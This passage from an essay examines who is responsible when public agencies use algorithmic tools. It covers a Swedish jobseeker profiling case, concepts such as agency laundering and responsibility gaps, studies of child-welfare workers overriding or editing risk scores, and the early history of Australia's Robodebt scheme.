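His remedy is to investigate both the individual mistakes and the faults in the organisation, then appoint particular people to oversee its design. If they neglect this, it will be clear whom to blame next time. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for avoiding names. It wrote that "information was not shared", which did not help anyone work out whose job needed to change. Appointing overseers would help future jobseekers more than the engineer, who would still not know who had wronged her.

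#### How designers see their own part

For *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police* (2023), Fest, Schäfer and colleagues interviewed 21 people who build or work on data systems for the Dutch police. The interviewees had a lot of freedom to decide when a system was good enough to use. Most projects had no agreed standard for acceptable accuracy, and one interviewee admitted that data scientists "just kinda make up" such things. None could recall checking their interpretation of the rules with a privacy officer or lawyer before building it into a system.

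The interviewees cared about privacy and fairness, and many had joined the police to do something for society. Yet they played down their own responsibility in several ways. About half felt far removed from citizens. About 85% pointed to the organisation, saying that managers made some of the decisions, colleagues reviewed the code, and a human would always check the output. Twelve said that a system was still an experiment, so people should expect mistakes. Some put off questions about values until a later version.

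Fest and colleagues attribute this to a new profession whose duties nobody has defined, and warn against assuming that other agencies are the same. But if the Swedish tool's developers thought similarly, they would have relied on the official to catch mistakes like the engineer's. The official did catch it, but the rules prevented him from correcting it.

### When an agency hides behind its tool

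Rubel and colleagues use the term **agency laundering** for a way of avoiding awkward questions about one's decisions. Their first example is a university department chair who wants to abolish a field of study. The chair appoints a committee whose members are certain to vote for abolition, then tells angry colleagues that the committee decided. The colleagues can ask why there was a committee, but they do not learn that they should ask about the chair's plan.

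Their definition has five conditions. Applied to the Swedish agency, they would be:

1. The agency is morally responsible for deciding who gets support.
2. It makes sure that the tool plays a part in causing these decisions.
3. It attributes morally relevant qualities to the tool, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how far the agency's own choices cause the decisions.
5. As a result, the agency fails to account for them adequately.

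The first three clearly apply, but they would also apply to honest delegation. A chair who appoints the same committee out of a belief in departmental democracy has not laundered anything, and only has to explain why the committee exists. The Swedish agency also had a genuine reason to delegate, since it wanted assessments to be more uniform.

The letter is harder to defend. The agency had published its limits, but nothing in the letter would have prompted the engineer to ask why the agency had chosen a limit of 47%. The letter therefore comes close to meeting the last two conditions, although the decision to use a tool does not.

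A case from Houston shows how a true statement can mislead. The school district dismissed teachers partly because of their scores from a statistical model, which it defended as a reliable measure of students' progress. Even if it was, a student's progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it, so the dismissed teachers got a misleading account of why they had lost their jobs. Similarly, an accurate estimate of the engineer's chance of finding a job would not by itself justify refusing to help her.

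Officials can obscure who is responsible for an automated decision without meaning to. One Swedish official presented an automated tool's results to jobseekers as a personal opinion. The official probably meant this kindly, but it encouraged the jobseekers to direct their questions to someone who could not answer them.

#### Ethics sinks

Schmitz and Bryson discuss a different mistake, that of holding the software itself responsible. They define an **ethics sink** as a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they wrongly regard something as a moral agent. If everyone in the engineer's office said only that "the robot decided", no person would be held responsible. They argue that software cannot bear the responsibility instead, because punishment works only on beings with a lasting aversion to it, and an operator can alter or delete a program's aversions at will.

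They argue that ethics sinks result from decisions about the technology and the institution, such as whether to keep records, who answers for an output, and whether people can check it, so they are never an inevitable result of using AI. Someone who is to answer for a decision needs both the freedom to make it and something to lose, but people in a moral crumple zone only have something to lose.

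Their confidence that officials can check outputs is less convincing. Their example is software that highlights disputed points in two documents, and an official can check those points by reading the documents. But nobody can verify at a first meeting that someone has a 44% chance of finding a job. An agency can test such estimates over thousands of cases, but then the people who run the tests are better placed to answer for the estimates than the official in the meeting.

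These ideas overlap, but they pick out different failures in the engineer's case:

| Idea | When it would apply to her refusal | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Several people shaped the refusal and none decided it alone | Each for their own part |
| Moral crumple zone | People blame the official, who had little control | Those who had more control |
| Agency laundering | The agency presents the result as a neutral finding and avoids explaining its limits | The agency |
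| Ethics sink | Staff treat the tool as the responsible party | The people behind the tool and the rules for its use |
| Responsibility gap | Nobody had enough control or knowledge to be to blame | Nobody |

Several of these can apply at once. An agency could evade responsibility for its decisions by attributing them to a tool, and also let an official take the blame when a refusal becomes a scandal.

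### The argument that nobody is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term **responsibility gap** in 2004. He argued that if a machine learns its own rules in use, its makers and users may be unable to predict what it will do, and nobody has enough control over it to be responsible for any harm it causes. *The Value of Responsibility Gaps in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Munch, Mainz and Bjerring, 2023) adopts a definition with three conditions: something that can act but cannot bear responsibility performs an action, no one else is fully responsible for that action, and a normal human who did the same would be.

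The main reply traces responsibility back to an earlier choice. Drunk drivers may have no control when they crash, but they did control whether to drink. Similarly, an agency that chooses an unpredictable system can be responsible for the harm that follows. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring find this reply puzzling because, if it always worked, there could be no responsibility gaps, and many philosophers believe there are some. But that belief could be wrong. A better defence of gaps is that an agency may choose a system carefully and for good reasons and still be unable to foresee a particular error.

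It is hard to find a responsibility gap in the engineer's case. People chose the limit of 47%, knew that the tool used only registered data, and took away the official's power to correct it, even if perhaps nobody could have predicted that the network would give her 44%. Rubel and colleagues add that claiming a gap can itself be a form of laundering. Their example is a toymaker who sells an inadequately tested robot that injures a child, then claims that machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have anticipated the injury.

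Adensamer and colleagues describe a more ordinary problem, a "responsibility vacuum", which arises when an agency introduces a system without settling who is responsible for its decisions. Developers, managers, auditors and officials can then each assume that someone else is responsible. Their questionnaire for employers asks who has each task, who bears the consequences of a failure and who has authority to change the system. It flags anyone responsible for a part of the system that they are not authorised to change, which would include the engineer's official.

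### Whether a gap could be a good thing

Most writers regard responsibility gaps as a problem. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring argue that there is at least one reason to welcome them, because being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer.

In one thought experiment, a government chooses between human officials and an AI system to decide applications for financial aid. Both make the same number and kinds of errors, so the same number of applicants wrongly lose money either way. If humans decide, some officials are responsible for those losses, whereas no official has done wrong if the AI decides.

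Responsibility can harm officials through its effects, such as guilt, blame or dismissal. More controversially, Munch, Mainz and Bjerring think that it is bad in itself. They ask readers to imagine having a daughter who is in hospital with another girl after a fight. One girl attacked the other, who only defended herself, but nobody will ever know which of them was the attacker. A parent would still hope that it was not their daughter, even though she will never be blamed or feel guilty.

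One objection to automating decisions to spare officials from doing wrong is that it also takes away their chance to do right, which presumably makes a life better. One reply is that avoiding wrong can matter more. Most people would rather decide two applications correctly than decide three correctly and reject a fourth out of racial prejudice, even though subtracting wrong decisions from right ones gives two in both cases. Another objection is that taking work away from people for their own good is paternalistic. The reply is that sparing officials from doing wrong is only one reason for automation, and other reasons may outweigh it.

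The philosopher John Danaher had already argued that machines could relieve people of the psychological burden of tragic choices, in which every option violates some obligation. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring's argument also applies when there is no dilemma and the wrongdoer feels no burden.

This argument doesn't help the engineer's official, because it assumes a system that decides alone. He still has to sign and deliver the decision, so he can feel guilty and take the blame for an error he cannot prevent. An agency that wants to spare its officials this should either give them real power over the decision or take their names off the letter.

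The engineer might reasonably object to the second option. She would have no one to argue with, and the agency would lose someone with a motive to notice mistakes. Adensamer and colleagues cite research in which people who felt accountable for a decision examined it more thoroughly and relied on automated advice less blindly. If a gap removes that motive, the thought experiment's assumption that human officials and the AI make equally many errors would no longer hold.

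### Feeling implicated without being at fault

The official may feel terrible even if he asked for an exception, explained the decision honestly and found the engineer other help. Bernard Williams described this kind of feeling in his 1976 paper *Moral Luck*, using the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels something that even a very sorry bystander does not, because he is the one who did it. Williams called this **agent-regret**. People rightly try to comfort the driver and tell him he was not to blame, but they would think less of him if he accepted this too easily.

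Agent-regret explains how the official can say "it was not my fault" and "I did that to her" and mean both. It also explains why proving that he had no control might not make him feel better, since he never thought he had any. He might want to make amends, perhaps by ringing an employer he knows.

Unlike the driver, who did not see the child in time, the official knew what the letter would do and sent it anyway. Agent-regret therefore suits the part he could not change. If he never asked for an exception because he wanted to go home, guilt would be more appropriate. Officials and the researchers who interview them may find it hard to tell these feelings apart. Whether officials report feeling guilty does not show whether they did wrong, or how seriously.

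### Whom other people blame

If moral crumple zones are common, people should tend to blame the human who works with a machine. Awad and colleagues found something like this in 2020 when they showed participants descriptions of accidents involving semi-automated cars. When the driver and the car both made mistakes, participants blamed the driver more than the car.

The evidence about public decisions is less clear. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reports two survey experiments with representative American samples, in which participants assessed a judge who had followed or rejected an algorithm's advice. Overall, participants blamed the judge neither less for following the algorithm nor more for rejecting it, although many ethicists had expected both effects. Advice from an algorithm made no more difference than advice from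 other sources. However, people who generally trusted elites blamed the judge more for disagreeing with the algorithm, and participants also assigned more blame when they thought a judge who agreed with it was abdicating responsibility.

People who choose to delegate a decision may be blamed less for it. Adensamer and colleagues report a laboratory study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl in which decision-makers could shift blame for bad outcomes more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. In the engineer's case, the agency's managers were the ones who delegated, since the official had no say in whether to use the tool. Together, these results give managers some reason to expect a tool to protect them from blame, but they don't assure the official that he will be protected if he follows it.

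None of these experiments tested his exact situation. The judge could choose whether to follow the advice. Participants might be more forgiving if they knew that an official had objected and could not change the result, but a jobseeker who receives the standard letter would not know that.

### What the law holds officials to

Legal liability is narrower than moral responsibility. Finland has had to work out how liability applies to automated decisions, because section 118 of its constitution makes officials personally responsible for the lawfulness of their official actions. Someone whose rights an official has violated can ask for the official to be punished and claim damages, but this is difficult to apply if no official made the decision. In 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticised the Finnish tax authority's automated decisions partly because it was unclear which officials were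 accountable for them.

Legislation in force since 1 May 2023 shifts responsibility from the individual decision to the work of setting up and running the automated procedure. An authority must document how it developed and tested the procedure, formally decide to put it into use, monitor its quality and deal with errors. Officials carry out these tasks, and the ordinary rules on liability apply to how they do so. An official who carelessly approved a faulty rule could therefore be liable without having seen any of the cases decided under it. If part of a case needs individual judgement, an official must assess that part and is responsible for the assessment.

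This is close to Thompson's idea of responsibility for design, and makes it harder for an authority to claim that the computer made the decision. But it does not guarantee that someone is liable for every bad result. Punishment generally requires intent or negligence, and officials do not have to pay damages for slight negligence, although their employer may have to. If several careful people approve a lawful rule that turns out badly for someone like the engineer, none of them has broken the law.

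The Finnish constitution also has an older rule that a rapporteur, who prepares a case and presents it for someone else to decide, shares responsibility for the decision unless he files an objection. The official who handled the engineer's case was in a similar position, since he could not determine the result. Under a rule like this, he could have recorded his objection and the facts about her contract, and his signature would not have implied that he agreed.

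## What officials do with outputs they disagree with

An official who gets a result that looks wrong can record an objection, deliver the result without comment, explain it as vaguely as possible, ignore it, formally override it, or change the data until the system gives a better answer. The choice depends largely on the rules, because an official who is free to ignore a score has little reason to fight it.

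In interviews that the researcher Thea Snow published in 2021, frontline officials commonly said they blended a tool's output with their own judgement and rarely deferred to it. But officials may not like to admit that they follow a computer, so records of their decisions are better evidence than what they say.

### Complying, and saying little about it

When a tool's result is binding, officials mostly comply. In 2020, Swedish officials could not place anyone in Prepare and Match on their own after a "no", and refusing to pass on the result would only have delayed it. Some staff in Allegheny County complied even though the county allowed overrides, because they knew others in the agency were tracking how often they disagreed with the tool.

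An official who follows an output they disagree with still has to decide what to tell the person it affects. The Swedish official who called the tool a black box told Carlsson that they explained its decisions "as superficially as possible".

This makes the meeting easier, but it can also leave an error uncorrected. Suppose the engineer's official doesn't know about the clause in her old contract. If he tells her that her 600 days on the register counted against her, she will probably explain why she was out of work for so long, and he will have grounds to ask for an exception. If he says only that the agency has made an overall assessment, she has no reason to mention the contract.

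A vague explanation also hides the official's disagreement from everyone else. The jobseeker assumes the official supports the decision, and the agency's records show no objection. If enough officials give vague explanations, managers can report in good faith that the tool is working smoothly.

### Disregarding a score in Douglas County

In Douglas County, Colorado, small teams of child welfare workers decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. The county gave them a tool that uses 460 pieces of data from child welfare and benefits records to predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years, expressed as a score from 1 to 20. At the time of the study, a score below 9 meant a less than 5% chance of removal, and a score of 20 meant a 35% chance.

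*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 recorded meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports. Unlike interviews, the transcripts show what workers said while deciding. The recordings come from a trial in which the county randomly chose which teams could see risk scores, so the teams had scores for only some of the reports.

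A team first read about the family's history and then read the new report. It discussed the case, reached a decision and only then opened the score. The process took about 12 minutes on average. The workers had learned in training that the score used no information from the new report and did not require them to do anything in particular.

When the score agreed with the team's decision, the team noted this and moved on. "If your decision is supported," one worker said, "you're good." Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that agreed with the team.

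Mid-range scores irritated the workers because they had to decide whether to investigate. One team could not decide about a complicated case, opened the score and found an 8, which did not help. Another worker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen showed the predicted percentage of children removed from home at each score. The teams could have agreed on a percentage above which they would investigate, but they discussed only the score.

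Teams spent the most effort on scores that contradicted their own judgment, trying to work out what was wrong with the score. They argued that the tool gave too much weight to a family's past or to particular problems such as alcohol, and that it lacked information about the circumstances. One team decided not to investigate the case of a child with a score of 19 because the agency had already looked into the concerns about the parents' drug or alcohol use. Another dismissed a score of 19 in a case of suspected neglect, partly because nothing in the report suggested that the child was malnourished.

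Some of these arguments were sound. For example, the tool could not account for an injury described in the new report, so a team that knew about the injury was right to give it more weight than a low score. Other arguments rested on a misunderstanding. Several workers wrongly assumed that the tool used parents' criminal records to calculate the score.

Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one case, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because important information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because colleagues were already reviewing an earlier report about the same child. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable with this, and the team alerted those colleagues and proposed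 a joint investigation.

Across the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate. If the scores had reflected the same dangers that the teams responded to, the teams would have investigated high-scoring children more often even without looking at the scores. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate association, but the result suggests that the scores and the teams' decisions were mostly based on different things, as in Allegheny County.

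The study did not track what happened to the children, so it cannot show whether the teams were right to disregard the scores. Their habit of looking for faults only in scores they disagreed with is worrying, because it would lead a team to dismiss a score as readily when the team was wrong as when the tool was. The recordings were also made soon after the tool was introduced, and workers knew researchers would watch them.

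These workers did not resist the tool on principle or see it as a threat to their authority. They could say that a score surprised them and move on to the next case, whereas a Swedish official in 2020 had to deliver the surprising result to the person concerned. Even so, one team worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision "because of the score". The county avoided much of the conflict that binding tools cause, but the tool had very little effect on its decisions.

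### What makes overriding rare or common

Research on why officials follow automated systems too readily has focused on the limits of human attention and reasoning. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) instead examines the conditions in which staff at Polish employment offices worked with a profiling algorithm. It identifies four types of influence on how well staff can oversee such a system: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Cases from Sweden and the United States show how each can make overrides easier or harder.

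Policy includes the rules on who may override an output and what they must do first. In 2022, Swedish officials still needed a committee's approval to place someone in the provider programme if the tool had given that person a "no". They had more freedom to send a person to other kinds of support, or to let someone with a "yes" look for work alone. Rambjer examined 130,705 decisions that 892 officials made that year and found that the officials departed from the tool's output in 13.5% of cases on average.

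That average combines two very different rates. When the tool recommended that people look for work on their own, officials placed about 9% of them in a programme. When it recommended a programme, officials let about 54% look for work on their own. The second figure may be too high. The agency had no single record of each decision, so Rambjer had to infer many of them from whether the person started a programme within three months, and some people may have failed to start for other reasons.

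Organisation includes managers' expectations and the order in which people work. Under the Douglas County procedure, each team reached a decision together before opening the score, which made disagreement easy. A Swedish official normally met the jobseeker alone and started with the tool's result on the screen, so disagreeing meant arguing against a decision that seemed to have been made.

Managers may also misjudge how much a tool influences decisions. Assadi's 2014 survey for IFAU found that officials considered the Swedish agency's earlier profiling tool of limited use, while managers overestimated its influence. Managers who make this mistake may credit a tool for good results, or blame it for bad ones, when officials have hardly used it.

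Professional training affects whether officials can recognise a bad result. Staff at the Allegheny hotline had learned to assess calls before the county introduced its tool. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) suggest in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that this training helped staff notice wrong scores, and ask whether people who have only worked with a score would do as well.

The technology determines what officials can check. Swedish officials saw only the tool's recommendation, so they could not tell a narrow result from a clear one. Allegheny staff could compare the score with a family's records, but they got no explanation of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether one would have helped. It might have exposed errors in the data, or it might have looked so convincing that staff stopped checking the records.

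Officials can also influence a result before it appears. Poland introduced profiling to make the selection of jobseekers more uniform, but *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how staff had to make many judgements about people to use the software. No legal rules governed these judgements, and they depended heavily on how the conversation with the jobseeker went. An official who has already steered the result this way does not need to override it, so a low override rate does not prove that officials agree with a tool or that they feel powerless.

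### Changing the data to get a better result

**Repair work** is the extra work people do to keep a process going after a system has disrupted it. Saxena and Guha describe it in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, which draws on two years of research at a private agency that provides child welfare services for the state of Wisconsin. Saxena observed 80 meetings there and then interviewed 20 staff members.

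Much of the repair work concerned an assessment called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS). Its designers meant its 104 questions to help the people around a child share information and plan care. The state later also used the answers to decide which mental health services a foster child should receive, how specialised the foster home should be, and how much the foster parents should be paid. Caseworkers had to use the result, but they could change it by changing the answers they entered.

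One child became severely ill every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to stop working to care for the child full-time. CANS covers only the previous 30 days, so an accurate assessment in the autumn would not have shown what the family was about to need. Staff therefore raised the scores in advance, which made the answers false for the past month but produced a better estimate of the help the child would need.

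Caseworkers also raised scores to keep foster homes from turning a child away. They considered the basic payment too low, good homes were scarce, and moving a child repeatedly does harm. The payment formula added to the problem, because staff repeated the assessment every six months and the payment fell if the child had improved. One supervisor complained that foster parents who worked hard to help a child recover could end up with half as much money as those who made no effort.

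Repair work did not always help the child. Sometimes CANS recommended a residential care centre, but the centres had few places, so staff changed the scores to let the child go to a group home or foster home that was poorly equipped to help. The edited data then make an inadequate placement look suitable and hide the shortage that caused it.

A programme director rejected the idea that staff were cheating. The director regarded CANS as a kind of policy and said that caseworkers had always interpreted policy and bent it where necessary "to make it work for the people". This is close to Lipsky's account of discretion, but an official who bends a rule can write down why, whereas these caseworkers had to enter something untrue. New staff learned from experienced colleagues how to obtain higher payments without attracting attention.

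Because of the false data, children went to therapy they did not need, and an agency short of money had to pay for it. Some foster parents also took advantage of the practice. According to one supervisor, a foster parent who had received $1,500 for one child would treat this as the standard rate and press the caseworker to score the next child high enough to match it.

Whether a result is repaired also depends on which caseworker a child has. A caseworker who is unwilling to enter false answers may obtain less money for a foster family than a colleague would have for the same child. Because the edited result looks like an ordinary one, the formula's designers get no sign that it is failing, whereas an override would at least have shown them that an official disagreed.

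### Whether civil servants defer to algorithms

The workers in Douglas County and Wisconsin hardly fit the common worry that people accept whatever a computer tells them. Psychologists have found this tendency, called automation bias, among pilots and in health care, but few researchers had tested for it in public administration. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*.

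Participants imagined sitting on a school board and deciding which of three new teachers would lose her job. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. Some participants were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others were told that human consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants could not follow both.

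| Participants | Dismissed the teacher with the lowest score: algorithm | Dismissed the teacher with the lowest score: human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Very few people followed the score, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The small differences in the first two experiments could easily be due to chance. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the score when it came from the algorithm, which is the opposite of automation bias.

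The timing of the study may explain part of this. The civil servants took part in February 2021, just after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority used an algorithm to select families for fraud checks. About a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the experts, but the difference was not significant.

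The second and third experiments also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname. Members of the public dismissed her in 12.3% of cases, compared with 8.6% when she had a typical Dutch surname. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, and the difference was no larger for the algorithm than for the human experts. Civil servants dismissed the teacher less often when she had the Moroccan surname, in 5.0% of cases compared with 8.3% when she had the Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

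These results are reassuring about only one kind of deference. The participants saw the conflicting evaluation beside the score, but automation bias also includes failing to look for conflicting evidence. A busy official who sees a plausible result may never ask the question that would reveal the mistake. The participants also had no manager counting how often they overrode the score.

Ignoring the score does not show good judgement either. Participants were told that it predicted performance with 95% accuracy. If that had been true, many of those who overrode it would have dismissed the wrong teacher. To find out whether overrides help, researchers need to know what happened to the people affected by them.

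### Whether overrides improve decisions

#### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A technical fault let researchers study how officials respond to outputs they disagree with, under conditions nobody could ethically have created with real children. After Allegheny County introduced its screening tool in August 2016, some database searches wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes received incorrect information about a family's history. Most of the scores staff saw were right or nearly right, but some were much too low or too high.

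De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation. The remaining 11,802 reports dated from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool was introduced.

Staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, but only about 30% of the others. After the visits, the agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range, which suggests that staff were right to investigate them.

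The same was true of the most serious cases, the families whose correct score for the risk of removal was 18 or more and whom the tool should have flagged for investigation. Staff investigated these families about as often when the fault hid the danger as when it did not, even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

Staff were less successful at protecting families from scores that were too high. They caught some of the false alarms but still investigated 57% of the families that the tool flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged families. Some of these investigations may have been justified, since a mistaken flag means only that the correct score was below 18, and the call may have given good reason for concern.

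One explanation for the difference is that overriding a flag required a supervisor's approval, but investigating a family with a low score did not. Staff may also have feared missing an abused child more than investigating a family unnecessarily. That fear would also explain why both changed decisions in Douglas County were decisions to investigate.

The tool influenced staff decisions. Staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but among families whose correct score called for a flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. The share of investigations that led to no services fell from 63% to 56%. The county thus appears to have benefited both from the tool and from staff who did not always follow it.

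In this successful case, staff were well placed to find the errors because the correct information was in records they could open. The Swedish tool often lacked a fact that was in no record, and an official could learn it only by asking the right question.

#### Racial differences

Cheng and colleagues studied the same county in 2022. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, they found that decisions made by the tool alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding mistaken scores.

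De-Arteaga and colleagues found much less change when they compared decisions before and after the tool arrived. The share of reports that staff investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children, but the tool did not significantly change the differences between them. The two findings are compatible because staff decisions can be fairer than the tool's would have been, yet no fairer than they were before staff had the tool.

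Elsewhere, giving child protection workers access to an algorithm reduced racial differences in investigations of low-risk children, according to *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment by Grimon and Mills. A low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. The tool could not have had this effect if workers had disregarded low scores as consistently as the Douglas County teams did.

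#### What Swedish overrides achieved

The Swedish overrides are harder to judge because nobody can observe how a person who joined a programme would have done without it. Rambjer used the fact that jobseekers could not choose their official. Some officials sent nearly everyone to look for work alone, so their jobseekers' results come close to showing how a whole group would do without a programme. Rambjer estimated the missing outcomes from the pattern across officials and compared the officials' choices with those the tool would have made.

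The comparison covers people who had to look for work on their own. If many of them find jobs, the decision-maker has been good at identifying who can manage without support. With random selection, 55.6% would have found full-time work within six months. The tool's selections would have raised that figure by 1.8 percentage points, while the officials' selections raised it by about 0.5 points. Overrides removed most of the tool's small advantage over chance.

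Some overrides were much better founded than others. Officials had to give a reason when they departed from a recommendation to use a provider, and Rambjer compared the reasons for letting people look for work alone with what happened to them:

| Official's reason | People | In full-time work within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Already working to some extent, or about to start a job | 1,164 | 79% |
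| Good chance of finding work | 502 | 62% |
| Already getting help from an organisation funded by employers and unions | 295 | 39% |
| On the board of a company | 448 | 38% |
| Declined the programme | 195 | 24% |

Officials helped most when they knew a specific fact, such as the date someone would start a job. Their own predictions were also better than chance, since 62% of the people they expected to find work did so. This gives some support to the officer who thought the tool underestimated certain graduates, although the figures do not show how many of these people were graduates.

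The jobseekers who declined were much less likely to find work, so by the agency's standard of need, officials excused some of the people who most needed support. Some of these decisions may still have been right, because officials were supposed to take jobseekers' wishes into account, and someone who does not want coaching may gain little from it. These cases show that officials often weren't trying to predict who would find a job.

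The average official's rate of overrides also appears to have lowered the share of jobseekers in full-time work within six months by about 1.4 percentage points, compared with always following the tool. This may be partly because people in programmes have less time to look for work, but Rambjer attributes most of the loss to officials' choice of participants. After a year the effect on employment was no longer statistically clear, though earnings over the year were still about 3% lower.

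Officials did make access to programmes more equal between people born in Sweden and immigrants:

| Share given or recommended a programme | Tool alone | After officials' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Sweden | 6.6% | 12.7% |
| Immigrants | 16.1% | 15.3% |
| Women | 9.7% | 12.3% |
| Men | 8.4% | 14.3% |

Officials narrowed the first gap almost entirely by giving more places to people born in Sweden. Employment then fell among people born in Sweden and did not change among immigrants, so the extra places seem to have left those who got them worse off, at least at first. Officials also gave more of the extra places to men, which Rambjer counts as a new bias against women.

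These results come from 2022 and the old model. They cover at most about a year after each decision, so longer training courses could still have benefits that appear later. The officials who did better than the tool had about the same experience and pay as their colleagues, but they overrode it less often.

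## When staff warned of wrong decisions: Australia, the Netherlands and Britain

Overriding a decision helps one person, but to correct a systematic error for everyone, an official has to persuade someone with the power to change the system. Officials in Australia and the Netherlands tried to do this years before their governments acted. In Britain, caseworkers at the Legal Aid Agency had few ways to try.

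### How Robodebt created false debts

In 2015 the Australian government started a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services compared what people on benefits had reported earning with what their employers had told the tax office. Staff at Centrelink, the department's benefits service, previously had to check any difference themselves, according to The Canberra Times. Robodebt instead required the person on benefits to disprove it.

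The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes the procedure. The department:

1. took a person's pay for the whole tax year from the tax office's data
2. spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, which is called **income averaging**
3. compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits
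4. asked the person for evidence that they had not under-reported
5. demanded repayment if they did not provide it.

Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She truthfully reports that she has no income.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
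| Averaged pay per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared pay per fortnight | None, as she claimed no benefits | $1,000 |

She seems to have hidden 13,000 dollars. Suppose, using invented rates, that she received benefits of 500 dollars a fortnight, and that someone earning 1,000 dollars a fortnight would have been entitled to only 100. The system calculates a debt of 400 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights, or 5,200 dollars in all, although she owes nothing. The average is too low for the months when she worked, but this does not reduce the debt because she claimed no benefits then.

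A man who earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, claimed benefits in half of those fortnights and reported no income would have the same annual total but would really owe money. A few payslips would show the difference between the two people, which the annual figure does not.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined how the scheme began and why it lasted. According to a summary of its report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, officials seldom used income averaging before 2015, and when they did, they usually had the person's agreement and other evidence that the income was steady. In 2014 Human Services compared averaged debts with debts its staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed. That figure does not show how large the differences were, but it gave the department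 good reason to stop before sending any letters.

A pilot in 2015 was another warning. About 60% of the 2,600 people in it did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than it had assumed. The scheme averaged the income of people who did not respond, so many were likely to get a debt that nobody had checked. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, but a manager stopped it. The Royal Commission thought Campbell might have been told the results orally instead.

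Robodebt was much simpler than the Swedish neural network. Its central rule was a division by 26, and an official who had seen someone's payslips could show exactly where it had gone wrong.

### What Colleen Taylor reported

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, investigated differences between the two sets of income data. In early 2016 she wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk. According to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023), she told them that the department was asking staff "to ignore evidence that no debt exists" and so to commit fraud. She then took her concerns to an assistant director and a director.

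Taylor's complaint was stronger than the Swedish officer's because she was objecting to claims about past income, which payslips or bank statements could settle, while the officer disagreed with a prediction.

In January 2017, when the scheme was in the news, Campbell emailed all staff to assure them that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor knew this was wrong and wrote back to her. The Canberra Times reports that she described herself as a loyal employee who had only ever raised concerns internally, and told Campbell, "you are being misled". Senior officials met Taylor and told her they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change.

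Taylor assumed that Campbell did not know what was happening. But the Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had known since 2015 that the proposal put to Cabinet was misleading. It also found that her assurance to staff was false and that she had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. If Campbell already had enough information, giving her more could not have solved the problem.

Other staff described much rougher treatment. Johnson (2023), in *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report*, quotes a former Centrelink employee whose colleagues had objected to averaging at staff meetings. The employee wrote that managers threatened these colleagues when they tried to take the matter higher, and told them to "shut up and just do our job". Another wrote that the department dismissed them for speaking out, after they had contacted a national manager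 and the department's head and made a formal internal disclosure.

These accounts are anonymous, so each is hard to verify, but they fit the findings of a later disciplinary inquiry. According to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants ‘lost their way’ and broke rules* (2024), intimidating senior leaders had created a culture in which employees felt unable to raise risks, and colleagues often saw criticism as delaying the government's policy.

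### How the legal warnings disappeared

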